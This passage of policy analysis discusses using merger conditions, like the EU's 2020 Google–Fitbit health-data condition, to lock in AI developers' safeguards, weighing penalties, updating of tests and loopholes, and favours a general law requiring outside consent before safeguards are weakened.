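Merger conditions can cover conduct as well as prices. In 2020, the European Commission let Google buy the fitness-tracker company Fitbit on the condition that it not use Europeans' health data from the devices for advertising. The condition lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more. A similar condition for an AI developer would need a way to update technical requirements, because tests written for today's models could be useless within two years. A monitor could approve updates as long as they didn't lower the overall level of protection.

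The penalty would have to be large enough to deter the owner. If an owner expected to gain $2 billion by dropping a safeguard and put the chance of getting caught at one in four, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. An order to withdraw the model might work better, since it would remove the gain.

Merger conditions still would not have applied to most of what has happened so far, such as Anthropic dropping its pause commitment or competitors speeding up after ChatGPT's release, because neither involved an acquisition. A large company could also try to avoid them by hiring a developer's staff and licensing its models, although Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. Conditions on one developer would also leave its rivals free to move faster, which could push its owner to ask for the conditions to be relaxed. A law requiring every large developer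 to keep a minimum set of safeguards, and to get an outside body's consent before weakening them, would cover these cases as well as mergers. Conditions on a particular deal make most sense as a stopgap until such a law exists, or to preserve something a general law could not easily require, such as a foundation's right to stop a release.
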